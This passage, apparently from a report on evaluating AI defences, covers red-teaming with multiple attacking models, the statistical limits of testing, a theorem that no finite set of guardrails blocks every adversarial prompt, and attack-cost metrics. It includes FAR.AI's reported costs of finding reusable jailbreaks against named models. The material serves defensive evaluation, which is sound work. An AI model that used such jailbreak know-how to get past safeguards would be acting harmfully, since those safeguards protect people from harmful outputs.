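Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. They also ran three times as many battles, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain. The defenders were single models rather than stacks, and most combinations of task and models had only five battles. The design would work equally well for a stack, provided the attacker is given only the information the real system would reveal.

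### What a test cannot show

Testing can prove that a layered defence can fail, but not that it would withstand a better attack than those tried. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no breach, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.3% limit applies only to the attack tested, and a different attack could succeed more often.

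Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical guarantees, such as those from randomised smoothing, give a lower limit. Most stacks have no useful lower limit, because nobody has a proof that covers the detector and purifier together.

Vassilev (2026) proved in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can protect a system that accepts open-ended text against every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding those statements as axioms leaves other true statements unprovable.

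Guardrails have the same problem. A developer can block each newly discovered prompt, but the longer list of rules is still finite, so the theorem still applies. Vassilev counts as guardrails filters on training data, safety training and classifiers in the model, and programs that check its output. The theorem also applies when these are stacked, because the combined set is still finite.

The theorem proves that a successful prompt exists but, as NIST stresses, gives attackers no method for finding it. It also doesn't show how long the search would take. The theorem is less relevant to the image stack, because only finitely many images lie within 8/255 of a given picture, and methods such as randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for small changes.

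### Measuring the attacker's cost

Vassilev proposes aiming instead to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Defenders would have to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through.

A test can report progress towards this aim in money, computing time or queries. Let D be the cost of developing an attack, c the cost of each attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected cost of n breaches is then

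D + n · c / p.

If each attempt on the invented stack costs $0.50 in computing time and succeeds with probability p = 0.41, a breach costs about $1.22 on average. If an attempt on the purifier alone costs $0.40 and succeeds 62% of the time, a breach costs about $0.65. The detector therefore nearly doubles the cost of a breach. Developing the attack may add far more. If that takes $20,000 of expert time, the first breach costs about $20,001, while 10,000 breaches cost about $3.22 each.

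Testers should report the cost of developing an attack separately from the cost of each breach, because once somebody publishes the attack code, the next attacker pays little more than $1.22 per breach.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI used a measure of this kind for language models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It combined known techniques for bypassing safeguards into a toolkit and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one reusable method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

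FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding an attack method that worked on Grok 4.5 at $58 across all the domains tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

Ranking models by the price of an attack is more informative than listing models that all failed at least once. The low price of $58 shows that a cheap attack exists, and a more skilled attacker might pay less. But the high price of $14,000 applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit and puts in little effort. For some of the models, expertise increased the number of reusable methods about tenfold.
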